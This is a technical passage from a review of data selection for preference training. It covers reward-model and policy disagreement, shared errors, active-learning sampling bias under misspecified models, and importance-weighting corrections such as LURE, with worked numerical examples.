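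The benchmark also includes a reward model and a DPO-trained policy built on the same base model. The reward model was right on 62.7% of the pairs and the policy, judged by its implicit rewards, on 55.4%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 49% of the pairs, and the reward model would be wrong on 42% of those, compared with 37% overall. Disagreement with such a weak policy therefore barely raises the chance that the reward model is wrong. Most of the disagreements are on pairs the policy hasn't learned to judge correctly, which are the pairs developers hope to find when they select large gaps.

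Reward models can also be less accurate on the policy's own responses than on a standard test. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 StackExchange questions and asked people which answers they preferred. The reward model did well on ordinary test data but contradicted the human choice on 35% to 40% of these pairs. People also disagree with one another, so not every mismatch is a reward model error. Still, developers often select from pairs that the policy has written, and an error rate of 15% may be too low an estimate for those pairs.

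More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately reverse some labels and check whether the policy contradicts them. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They trained a small language model on the pairs and flagged those whose labels it strongly contradicted. After two passes through the data, 24% to 50% of the flagged pairs had reversed labels, compared with 17% to 42% after one pass. The two-pass share was higher when more labels had been reversed. The increase from one pass to two fits the idea that a better policy's disagreements are more informative, although the one-pass runs also seem to have used a looser threshold for flagging.

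The flags caught 30% to 31% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others. A strong contradiction therefore multiplied the odds of a reversed label by about 2.5. Disagreement with an independent policy that is right a little over 70% of the time would have the same effect. The true multiplier may be somewhat higher, because some of the labels the researchers didn't reverse were probably already wrong. In a simulation where the model could represent the true preferences exactly and only clear-cut pairs had reversed labels, 91% of the flags were correct.

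Reversed labels are harder to detect when a pair's true margin is small. Luo and colleagues considered someone who knows the true margin d, sees one human label and must decide whether it has been reversed, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a margin of 1 and under 2% for a margin of 4. Even a perfect policy would contradict many labels on close pairs because people don't always choose the better response.

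*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found a signal of similar strength. Its method uses the implicit margin during training to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or close to a tie. When 20% of the labels were reversed at random, a randomly chosen reversed pair got a higher estimate of being reversed than a randomly chosen normal pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the original data, the same estimate predicted which labels a separate reward model would disagree with, scoring 78% on the same measure.

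Both experiments added mistakes by reversing preferences at random, so those mistakes were independent of the policy's own errors. A reward model's mistakes may be correlated with the policy's errors. Cho and colleagues warn that the implicit margin may be misleading when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

### Shared mistakes stay hidden

A policy and a reward model often learn from similar data, and the policy may already have trained on the reward model's labels. Suppose they are 80% and 85% accurate, as before, but the policy also makes 110 of the reward model's 150 mistakes. They now disagree on only 130 pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 40 of them. The reward model still makes as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them show up as disagreements because the policy shares most of them.

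| Policy | Pairs in disagreement | Reward model wrong on these | Share wrong | Reward model mistakes that the policy shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, independent errors | 430 | 90 | 21% | 60 |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 290 | 120 | 41% | 30 |
| 95% accurate, independent errors | 185 | 142.5 | 77% | 7.5 |
| 80% accurate, 110 shared mistakes | 130 | 40 | 31% | 110 |

If both models overrate a response by the same amount, that error cancels in the gap between their margins, just as the true margin does. If the two models' errors have unit variance, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.8 lowers the mean reward model error in the top 10% of gaps from 1.24 to about 0.55. Selecting pairs with large gaps therefore picks up fewer reward model mistakes, but a small gap also becomes much weaker evidence that the reward model is right.

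*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such overlap between separately trained models. It studied a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Even on this data, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 then judged the responses. It agreed with the human label 86% of the time on pairs where the reward model had agreed with people both before and after training on this dataset, but only 34% of the time on pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times.

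Either the human labels on those pairs are often wrong, or the two models share a mistaken idea of what is helpful or harmless. Revel and colleagues find that noisy labels are part of the cause. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels may be wrong, compared with 6% for UltraFeedback. But those estimates come from Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. If that model shares a mistake with the reward model, Cleanlab will count correct human labels as noise. More agreement among models can't show which explanation is right unless their errors are known to differ.

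In the example with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, the correlation between implicit and explicit margins would be 0.8. *Less is More* found a weak correlation, which suggests that policies and reward models do not always overlap this much. A weak correlation limits how large the shared errors can be, but it also means that the two models' separate errors are large compared with the true margins, so the gap is mostly error. The policy in that comparison was a small model trained on only 2,000 pairs. A policy trained for longer on the reward model's own labels would probably share more of its mistakes. The implicit margins of two policies from the same family, with one billion and three billion parameters, were strongly correlated.

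### One bias can fill the selected set

A systematic error enlarges the gap for the same kind of pair every time. Suppose again that a reward model overrates bulleted lists, here by 2 each, and that 10% of the pairs in a collection compare a list with a paragraph. The policy doesn't have this bias, both models also make random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the responses are randomly ordered.

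List pairs then make up about 26% of the top 10% of gaps. If the developers keep only the top 1%, the share rises to about 58%. In nearly all of these pairs, the reward model overrates the list. The stricter cut-off therefore makes a bias that affected a tenth of the collection affect more than half of the training pairs, even though it may look like a way to keep only the best data.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a related gap score on data with either random or systematic label errors. The systematic errors came from reversing labels according to response length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. This gap measures how fragile a pair's margin is during training, not how far the policy is from a reward model. Pairs with large gaps contained a higher share of bad labels, and the method protects the policy by giving them less weight, which is the opposite of selecting them.

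If the policy had the same bias towards lists, the bonus would cancel out and list pairs would make up only about 10% of the selected set, as they do in the collection. The reward model would still mislabel many of them, and training would still teach the policy to prefer lists. But the gap scores would not distinguish these pairs from the rest.

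## Sampling bias and misspecified models in active learning

Training on selected data can make a model worse even when every label is correct, because the selected pairs differ from those the model will later be used on. Active learning researchers studied this problem long before preference training existed. They mostly used small models and labels that did not depend on the model being trained, so their results show how much harm selection alone can do.

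### Why selected data give the wrong average

Let p be the distribution of pairs in the whole collection and q the distribution of the selected pairs. Developers want a model whose average loss is low under p, but training on the selected set lowers the average under q:

wanted: low E_p[loss], minimised: E_q[loss].

In a random sample, q differs from p only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows. Under selection the difference remains, so a larger selected set gives a more precise estimate of the average under q, when the target is the average under p.

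In the earlier example, bulleted lists appeared in 10% of all pairs in the collection but in 26% of the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Suppose training could end with either of two reward models.

| Reward model | Errors on list pairs | Errors on other pairs | Errors on the collection | Errors on the selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

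Model A is better on the collection, but training on the selected set favours B. A test set drawn from the selected pairs would also favour B, so it would not reveal the problem.

### A group that the learner never checks

Sampling bias can also stop a learner from discovering a mistake. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with points in four groups along a line. From left to right, the groups hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner has to choose a threshold, and it labels points to the left of it minus and points to the right plus.

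The true labels are minus in the far-left group and plus in the second and far-right groups. The third group is minus in its left half and plus in its right half, as the paper's error rates imply. No threshold labels every point correctly. The best one lies just to the left of the second group and mislabels only the left half of the third, for an error of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the third group labels that group correctly but mislabels the whole second group, for an error of 5%.

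The learner starts with the labels of a few random points, which probably come from the two large groups. (Ten random points miss the second group about 60% of the time.) It puts its first threshold about halfway between the large groups, inside the third group, and then repeatedly requests the label of the point nearest the threshold, which is always in the third group too. The learner therefore settles on the threshold with 5% error, however many labels it requests. It remains confident that the second group is minus and never requests a label from that group. Random sampling would draw one label in twenty from the second group and would eventually find the better threshold. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, where there are more places for such a group to go unnoticed.

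Selecting preference pairs with small implicit margins carries the same risk. If a policy is confidently wrong about some type of prompt, its margins there are large, so the rule skips those pairs, as M_AP does. M₊ would rank them highly only if the reward model doesn't share the mistake.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a way to avoid this problem. The learner keeps every threshold that is still plausible given the labels so far, rather than only the best one, and asks for a label wherever these thresholds disagree. After a few labels from the two large groups, every threshold between them is still plausible. Some classify the second group as plus and others as minus, so the learner asks for a label there. Where all the plausible thresholds agree, the learner fills in the label itself and keeps the point, so the training set still has the same mix of points as the population.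 A filled-in label can be wrong, but it changes the measured error of every remaining threshold by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Nobody can list every plausible setting of a neural network's parameters. A set of separately trained reward models is a rough substitute, but it finds the overlooked group only if the models disagree there. Dasgupta and Hsu instead propose sorting the unlabelled data into clusters and drawing random points within each. Most queries then go to clusters with mixed labels, but every cluster has some chance of being checked.

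### When the model cannot represent the truth

The threshold learner got stuck partly because no threshold fits all four groups. Its model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the truth. If some setting were right everywhere, it would have the lowest average loss under both p and q, and selection would mainly affect how quickly training found it. A misspecified model must make errors somewhere, and the selected data determine where.

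*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the model is y = bx, a line through the origin. Least squares on the points x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives a slope of 3.33. On the points 1 and 2 alone, it gives 1.8. At x = 4, where the true value is 16, the first line predicts 13.3 and the second predicts 7.2. The mean squared error over all four points is 5.2 for the first line and 22.8 for the second. A thousand more measurements, split evenly between 1 and 2, would leave the second slope at 1.8. With the correct model, y = bx², either set of points gives b = 1, so the prediction at 4 is right even from the points 1 and 2 alone.

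Active selection can be harmful even when the model is only slightly misspecified. In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama fitted a quadratic to 100 noisy measurements of a curve that also had a small cubic term. Sugiyama chose how widely to spread the inputs using a standard active learning method, which assumes the quadratic is correct, and compared this with drawing inputs at random from the test distribution. The table gives the average squared error in thousandths.

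| Coefficient of the cubic term | Random inputs | Standard active method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.34 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 3.27 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 303 |

With a cubic coefficient of 0.04, the curve looks almost the same as a pure quadratic, but the active method has already lost its advantage over random inputs. At 0.5, its error is 44 times that of random inputs. Widely spread inputs give more precise coefficient estimates when the quadratic model is correct, but they also put many measurements where the cubic term missing from the model is largest. On five of eight more realistic datasets, the standard method did no better than random inputs.

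Sugiyama's analysis also shows why collecting more data doesn't fix misspecification. The error from noisy labels shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, but the error from misspecification may not shrink at all. The standard method is justified only if the missing term is small compared with 1/√n, so with 100 times as many labels, the limit on the term's size is ten times smaller.

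Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* extends the point to a family of models that includes logistic regression, and therefore to Bradley-Terry reward models whose reward is a weighted sum of features. As the data grow, the fitted parameters approach the best ones for the distribution of the sampled data. These generally differ from the best parameters for the population, unless the model is well specified or the data are weighted to correct for the selection.

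A reward model can thus learn a systematic error from correct labels. Suppose that people value a bulleted list at +1 in answers to how-to questions and at −1 in other answers, and that each kind of question makes up half of the collection. A reward model with a single weight for lists can't represent both values. If it is trained on the whole collection, it gives lists a weight of 0. If it is trained on a selected set in which 80% of the questions are how-to questions, people prefer the list in about 64% of the pairs, and the weight rises to 0.57. The model then predicts that people prefer lists 64% of the time for other questions too, when they actually do so 27% of the time.

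### Learning preferences with the wrong model of choice

Sloman and colleagues say active learning bias occurs when a model trained on actively chosen data has a higher expected loss on the target population than the best model of its kind. They measured it in simulated preference learning, where a person accepts or declines a series of gambles. Each gamble offers a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L, and declining leaves the person's money unchanged.

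The learner assumes a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · |L|^α,

and the person accepts with probability σ(εV). This is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, with V in place of the difference in rewards. The learner estimates α, which determines how quickly the value of money levels off. The number ε is fixed in advance and sets how closely choices follow values.

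In the misspecified condition, the simulated people instead follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It multiplies losses by a factor Λ, here between 1 and 2, and distorts the probabilities. For an even chance of winning or losing $10, the learner's formula gives a value of zero whatever α is, so it always predicts acceptance half of the time. With α at 0.5, Λ at 1.5 and undistorted probabilities, the simulated person would accept this gamble only about 31% of the time.

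In each of 1,000 runs, the learner selected 100 questions from a set of 200 gambles, either at random or actively, by choosing the gamble whose answer should reveal the most about α. When people followed expected utility theory, both methods came close to the best possible loss, and active selection did so with fewer questions. But active selection led to consistently higher loss than random selection when people followed prospect theory. The bias was generally larger where the assumed theory fitted worse, though this relationship was weaker than in the paper's polynomial regression experiments.

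The researchers then lowered the assumed ε from 1 to 0.1 without changing the simulated people, so the learner expected much noisier choices. This reduced the active learning bias. For a gamble with V = 2, the predicted chance of acceptance falls from 88% to 55%, so a refusal is no longer very surprising and moves the estimate of α much less. In the regression experiments, assuming more noise changed both which inputs the learner chose and how it interpreted the results. When Sloman and colleagues kept the original inputs and changed only the assumed noise, the bias fell by nearly the same amount, so the benefit came mostly from interpreting the results more cautiously. However, a more cautious learner can conclude less from the same number of answers.

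Developers could not apply this remedy unchanged to a reward model, because the model's scores have no fixed scale. If they divided ε by ten, training could multiply the score differences by ten and restore the original predictions. They would need an assumption about noise that rescaling cannot cancel, such as a fixed chance that any label is reversed.

### Three requirements for selected data

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) proposes three requirements for data selected by a model that may be misspecified. The data should resemble the population (representative), reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters (informative), and reduce the training errors that would otherwise add to the errors the model can't avoid (de-amplifying).

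The last requirement comes from splitting up the squared error. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best function that the model can represent and f̂ the function it has learned. Averaged over the population,

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The term E[(f̄ − f*)²] is the error of the best available model, which no choice of data can change. E[(f̂ − f̄)²] measures how far the trained model is from that best model. The product term is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. If the best model overrates a response by 1 and the trained model rates it 1 higher still, the squared error is 4. If the trained model instead rates it 1 lower than the best model does, the errors cancel and the squared error is 0.

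In the straight-line example, f̄ has a slope of 3.33 and f̂ a slope of 1.8. The terms are 5.2, 17.6 and 0, which add up to the 22.8 found earlier. At x = 4, both errors push the prediction down. At the other three points they partly offset each other, and the products of the two errors sum to zero over all four points. The sum is always zero when f̄ is the least-squares fit of a linear model to the population. In nonlinear models, the product term can raise or lower the total.

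Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error. One factor in this limit is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in the population to its frequency in the training data. If some type of pair makes up 10% of a collection but only 2% of the selected set, this factor is at least 5. The limit assumes that every input has some chance of selection, so it does not apply to a rule that keeps only the top 40% of pairs.

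De-amplifying points are those where the learner's training error and its unavoidable error are currently in the same direction, so a label there would reduce the damage. The learner can't identify these points directly because it knows neither f* nor f̄. Tang and colleagues therefore train a second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first, and favour points where the two models differ widely. Their selection score multiplies three factors, which measure this disagreement, expected information and representativeness.

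Tang and colleagues tested the score on three tasks with misspecified models: fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve, locating sound sources and measuring how the body processes a drug. In all three, the full score led to lower error than random selection or a standard method for selecting informative data, but in the sound and drug tasks it also chose the least representative data of all the methods. The requirements can therefore conflict, and a selected set that looks unlike the population isn't always bad. Tang and colleagues don't know how close their upper limit is to the actual error, and the weights of the three factors still need tuning by hand.

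### When active questions lose their advantage

Misspecification does not always make active selection worse than random selection. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people choosing between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. The learner fitted a weighted sum of the patients' features to at most 50 answers. It chose comparisons at random, by closeness to its current decision boundary, or with a Bayesian method meant to pick the most informative question.

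Keswani and colleagues created misspecification by simulating people who used decision trees, let one feature change the importance of another, or relied on information that the learner couldn't see. The further the simulated people departed from the learner's assumptions, the smaller the advantage of active questions over random ones. Under severe misspecification, active questions did about as well as random ones, whereas Sloman and colleagues found that they did clearly worse. The results may differ because Keswani and colleagues counted correct predictions, while Sloman and colleagues used a loss that also penalises misplaced confidence. Keswani and colleagues also asked fewer questions, which may matter because Sugiyama's analysis implies that bias matters more as labels accumulate.

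The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, people had fixed values but made random slips, mostly when the two cases were close. The Bayesian method still outperformed random questions even when this noise was strong. In another version, people had slightly different values for every comparison, and both active methods lost nearly all of their advantage.

Actively chosen questions did worse than random ones in some simulations where people changed their minds. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers. Something similar could happen if a preference project revises its labelling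 guidelines halfway through.

### More wrong labels, or wrong labels in worse places

Pairs that are hard for a model are often hard for annotators too, so actively selected pairs may be mislabelled more often. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) distinguishes two ways this could cause harm. In the first, exposure, the learner receives a larger share of wrong labels. In the second, location, wrong labels near the decision boundary do more damage than the same number elsewhere.

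Uy compared random selection with uncertainty sampling, which requests the labels the classifier is least sure of. The three datasets covered breast tumours, forged banknotes and gamma-ray telescope signals. In each of 100 repetitions per dataset, a logistic regression started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more from a pool where up to 30% of labels were wrong on average. The noise reversed labels either completely at random or more often near the decision boundary of a separate reference model.

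With clean labels, uncertainty sampling was ahead on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over learning. On the tumour data, difficulty-dependent noise reduced this advantage by about one point more than random noise did, at six of the eight noise rates. It caused no such extra loss on the other two datasets. The average advantage of uncertainty sampling never fell below zero, even at the highest noise rate.

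To test whether the location of wrong labels matters, Uy raised the rate of random noise until the learner acquired about as many wrong labels as it had under difficulty-dependent noise. If location mattered, errors near the boundary should still have done more harm. None of the 24 comparisons showed this after correction for multiple tests, and in two comparisons on the telescope data, errors near the boundary did significantly less harm. The experiment matched the average share of wrong labels only at the end of training, so Uy does not conclude that location never matters.

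These results make exposure the more urgent concern, and selecting pairs with large gaps can produce a lot of it. In the earlier worked example, selecting the tenth of pairs with the largest M₊ raised the share of wrong labels from 15% to 32%. But Uy's reversed labels could fall on either side of the boundary, so many of their effects may have cancelled out. The experiment didn't test errors that push the boundary in one direction, such as those of a reward model that always overrates lists.

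Uy also found that whether uncertainty sampling helped could depend on the measure. On clean telescope data, it improved final accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the classifier's scores rank the examples, by 2.2 points. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of real signals detected fell by 9.2 points. This matters for reward models because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the responses they score highest. A reward model's accuracy on close pairs may improve while its ranking elsewhere gets worse.

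### How far the results apply to neural reward models

The problem of the wrong average applies to any model, because it follows from the distribution of the data. The effect of misspecification applies less clearly to large neural networks. Such a network can easily learn that lists suit some questions and not others, so it would avoid the error in the single-weight example if the selected set contained enough of both kinds. But if the set contains few pairs of some type, the network has to extrapolate from the rest, and it may get those pairs wrong even though it has the capacity to represent the truth.

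A larger network also can't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it can't represent this cycle. Trained equally on all three pairs, it gives the responses equal rewards. Trained only on A against B and B against C, it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, though most annotators prefer C. The predicted margin between A and C is also the largest of the three, so a rule that selects small margins is less likely to select that pair than the other two, even though comparing A with C would reveal the mistake.

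These effect sizes probably don't transfer to preference training. The simulations and tabular experiments used small models and little data. Even Sugiyama's more realistic tests fitted only 50 parameters to 1,000 labels, whereas preference training fits billions of parameters to tens of thousands of pairs. Pretraining may help a reward model judge types of response that selection has missed, but experiments on language models are needed to measure how much.

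The most important difference for entrenchment is still the source of the labels. One correct label from the second group on the line would have contradicted the threshold learner, but a reward model that shares the policy's mistake about such a group would confirm that mistake. Representative selection can bring the share of wrong labels back down to its level in the whole collection, but lowering it further requires labels from a source that doesn't make the same errors.

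## Reweighting selected pairs to undo sampling bias

Developers can undo the sampling bias in a selected set if they know how likely the selection rule was to pick each pair. They give the over-selected pairs less weight in the loss and the under-selected pairs more, a method called inverse-probability weighting. In the earlier example, bulleted lists appeared in 10% of the collection but in 26% of the selected set. The corrective weight for a list pair is therefore 10/26, or 0.38, and for any other pair it is 90/74, or 1.22. Reward model A made errors on 40% of list pairs and 10% of the others, so its weighted error rate on the selected set is

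0.26 × 0.38 × 40% + 0.74 × 1.22 × 10% ≈ 13%,

the same as its error rate on the collection. Model B's weighted rate is 14.5%, so A comes out ahead again.

The calculation works because the example assumes that each model has the same error rate on selected and unselected list pairs. In practice, selecting by gap score picks the list pairs with the largest gaps, which are not typical. Reliable weights must be based on each pair's own chance of selection rather than the size of its category.

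### Importance-weighted active learning

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes a method in which the learner sets each example's chance of being selected, so that chance is known. Examples arrive one at a time. For each one, the learner computes a probability p and requests the label with that probability. If it requests the label, it stores the example with a weight of 1/p; otherwise, it skips the example. It then fits the model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

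An example with loss ℓ adds ℓ/p to the total if the learner requests its label, which happens with probability p, and adds nothing otherwise. On average it adds ℓ, the same as if the learner requested every label. The weighted loss of any fixed model is therefore an unbiased estimate of its loss on the population. If p never falls below some minimum p_min, the learner converges to the best model in its class, even when no model in that class fits the data perfectly. In the worst case it needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1.

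Given enough data, such a minimum would have led Dasgupta and Hsu's threshold learner to the better threshold. The learner missed it because it never requested a label from the second group on the line. That group held 5% of the data, so 1,000 new points would include about 50 of its members. With a minimum probability of 0.1, the learner would request at least five of their labels on average, and at a weight of 10 those five would count as much as all 50.

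To choose p, Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every model whose weighted loss is still close to the lowest. They set p to the largest difference in loss that any two of these models could have on the new example, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The learner is therefore most likely to request labels that could help it choose among the remaining models. In telling handwritten 3s from 5s, it matched a learner given all the labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version for decision trees, with a minimum p of 0.1, requested between 40% and 82% of the labels on five other datasets. Compared with full labelling, its error rate was 0.4 and 3.1 points lower on two of these datasets and 0.1 to 0.8 points higher on the other three.

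### Weights for drawing from a fixed pool

Developers who select preference pairs usually have a fixed pool and take each pair at most once. Plain inverse-probability weights are then biased, because later draws can no longer pick the pairs that earlier draws took. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Let N be the number of pairs in the pool and M the number of draws. Let L_m be the loss on the pair taken in draw m, and q_m the probability that this draw had of taking that pair, given the earlier draws. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, estimates the average loss over the pool as

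(1/M) · Σ v_m L_m, where v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1).

Before draw m, the pool holds N − m + 1 pairs, so a uniform draw would select each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The product (N − m + 1) q_m is therefore the ratio of the selected pair's actual probability to its probability under a uniform draw. When this ratio is 1, the weight v_m is also 1.

For the first of 100 draws from 1,000 pairs, a pair that was ten times likelier than uniform gets a weight of

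1 + 900/999 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.19,

and one that was ten times less likely gets

1 + 900/999 × (10 − 1) = 9.11.

Plain inverse weights would be 0.1 and 10. LURE's weights are less extreme because the selected set covers part of the pool, and they all reach 1 when the set covers the whole pool.

LURE is unbiased because it averages simpler estimates that are themselves unbiased. At draw m, the losses of the pairs drawn earlier are already known, so their share of the pool average can be computed exactly. The new draw is used to estimate the share of all the pairs not drawn earlier, as L_m/(N q_m). For example, suppose three pairs have losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.6, and the first draw picks them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The possible estimates are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.60, and their probability-weighted average is also 0.6. Later estimates are unbiased too, once the share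 from the known losses is added. LURE combines the M estimates with fixed coefficients, chosen so that the expected weight of a draw is 1 whether it comes early or late.

The proof also assumes that the model being measured does not depend on the selected pairs. That is true when developers evaluate a finished model, but not when they train on the pairs.

### Pairs with no chance of selection

Every pair left in the pool must have a non-zero chance of selection at each draw, and top-k selection violates this condition. When Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of their pairs, the other 60% had no chance of selection. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* uses a threshold that excludes pairs in the same way. Weights can't correct for this afterwards, because each selected pair had a probability of 1, so its inverse weight is 1 and the weighted loss is the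 same as the unweighted one. Farquhar and colleagues show that when a rule ignores a fixed group of pairs, LURE underestimates the pool's average loss by exactly that group's contribution to it. If the ignored 60% have an average loss of 0.5, the estimate is 0.3 too low.

They suggest two ways to turn a fixed ranking into random draws. Softmax sampling draws a pair with score s with probability proportional to e^(Ts), so a larger T concentrates the draws on the highest scores. The other method picks a pair uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the pair with the highest score. Either method works with any score, including M₊ and M_AP.

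Reweighting adds variance because, under this scheme, it removes the bias largely by giving little weight to the pairs selected by score. With ε at 0.1 and 100 draws from 1,000 pairs, about ten draws are uniform, and the pairs they bring in have weights between 9.1 and 10. The 90 or so pairs selected by score share only about 5% of the total weight. By a common rule of thumb (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the whole set estimates the pool average about as precisely as 11 random pairs would. Raising ε to 0.5 increases that figure to just over 50, but half of the set is then random anyway.

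The rule of thumb treats losses as unrelated to weights, so a good score can do better than the rule predicts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate has no sampling error if each draw picks pairs in proportion to their losses. In the example with three pairs, the probabilities would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and every possible first draw would give exactly 0.6. DPO's loss is highest where the policy most strongly contradicts the label, and M₊ also tends to select those pairs. A score that is highest for implicit margins near zero would seldom select them, and when it did, a large weight would multiply a large loss.

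van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, built a case in which heavy weights do harm. Their data had two dense clusters inside a sparse ring of outliers, each labelled opposite to the nearest cluster. A linear classifier selected the examples by importance-weighted active learning, and a more flexible one trained on them. With 500 unlabelled points available, the flexible classifier's error was 4.2%, against 2.8% with random selection. With 10,000 points, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted the result. Van Tulder and Loog found this hard to trigger on purpose. On existing datasets, removing the weights improved some results and worsened others.

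Reweighting cannot restore the variety lost when pairs are left out. If a selected set contains one pair of a kind that would appear ten times in a random sample, a weight of 10 gives that kind the right total weight but does not recover the variety of the missing nine. A policy that needs to learn from such pairs may still learn less than it would from random data. The risk is greater when the model that scores the pairs differs from the model that trains on them, as it does in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*.

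A common compromise is to discard examples whose weight exceeds a threshold, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, derive a threshold that rises with sample size, since variance matters less in a large sample. For selected preference pairs, however, the discarded examples are the ones the score was least likely to pick, so discarding them restores part of the original sampling bias.

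### Training with corrective weights

Farquhar and colleagues found that their weights helped a simple model and slightly harmed a flexible one. In 1,000 runs of linear regression on a pool of 101 points, training with the weights lowered the test loss and brought it close to the optimum after a few labels. The flexible model was a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. The researchers made the task harder by randomising 10% of the labels and including 100 times as many zeros as nines. The weighted average was an unbiased estimate of a fixed network's loss and varied no more than the unweighted one. Yet networks trained with the weights had slightly worse test loss and accuracy than those trained without them. In variations with other images, balanced classes or a different kind of network, the weights made little difference or did slight harm.

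Farquhar and colleagues' explanation is that two biases had been cancelling out. A flexible network's training loss is too low because the network fits its training examples better than new ones, but actively chosen examples push the loss up because they are harder than average. On the digits the two effects were similar in size, so removing the sampling bias exposed the overfitting bias. Linear regression hardly overfits, so it had only the sampling bias to remove.

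This cancellation depends on selecting hard examples. A score that favours large explicit margins may select pairs that are already easy for the policy, and the sampling bias would then lower the training loss further. Reweighting might help more in that case, but the experiments did not cover it.

In large networks the weights may also stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on this number. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the class, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their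 random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

Weights influence which errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all. If a network classifies every training example correctly, there are no training errors to trade off. In the simplest case, a straight boundary between two separable classes, long training moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. That position depends on where the points are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why weights lose influence in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton restored some of that influence by penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation), but the strength of the correction then depended on the size of the penalty.

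A policy with billions of parameters can probably fit tens of thousands of preference pairs, including the mislabelled ones. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model may not prevent this. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO can overfit them and ignore the penalty. Short training runs may be safer. Luo and colleagues made only one or two passes through their pairs, and a run that short may end while the weights on the pairs still affect the policy.

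### Weights do not correct labels

Even perfect weights only change how much each pair counts. When a reward model has supplied the labels, the weighted loss estimates

(1/N) · Σ loss(policy, pair n, reward model's label for pair n),

which is the policy's disagreement with the reward model over the whole pool. In the earlier worked example, the reward model mislabelled 15% of all pairs but 32% of the tenth with the largest M₊. If developers replaced the strict cut-off with random draws that favour large M₊, correct weights would bring the weighted share of wrong labels back down to 15%, but no lower. A policy that ranked every pair as a careful person would still appear to be wrong on 15% of them, while one that copied all of the reward model's mistakes would appear to be perfect.

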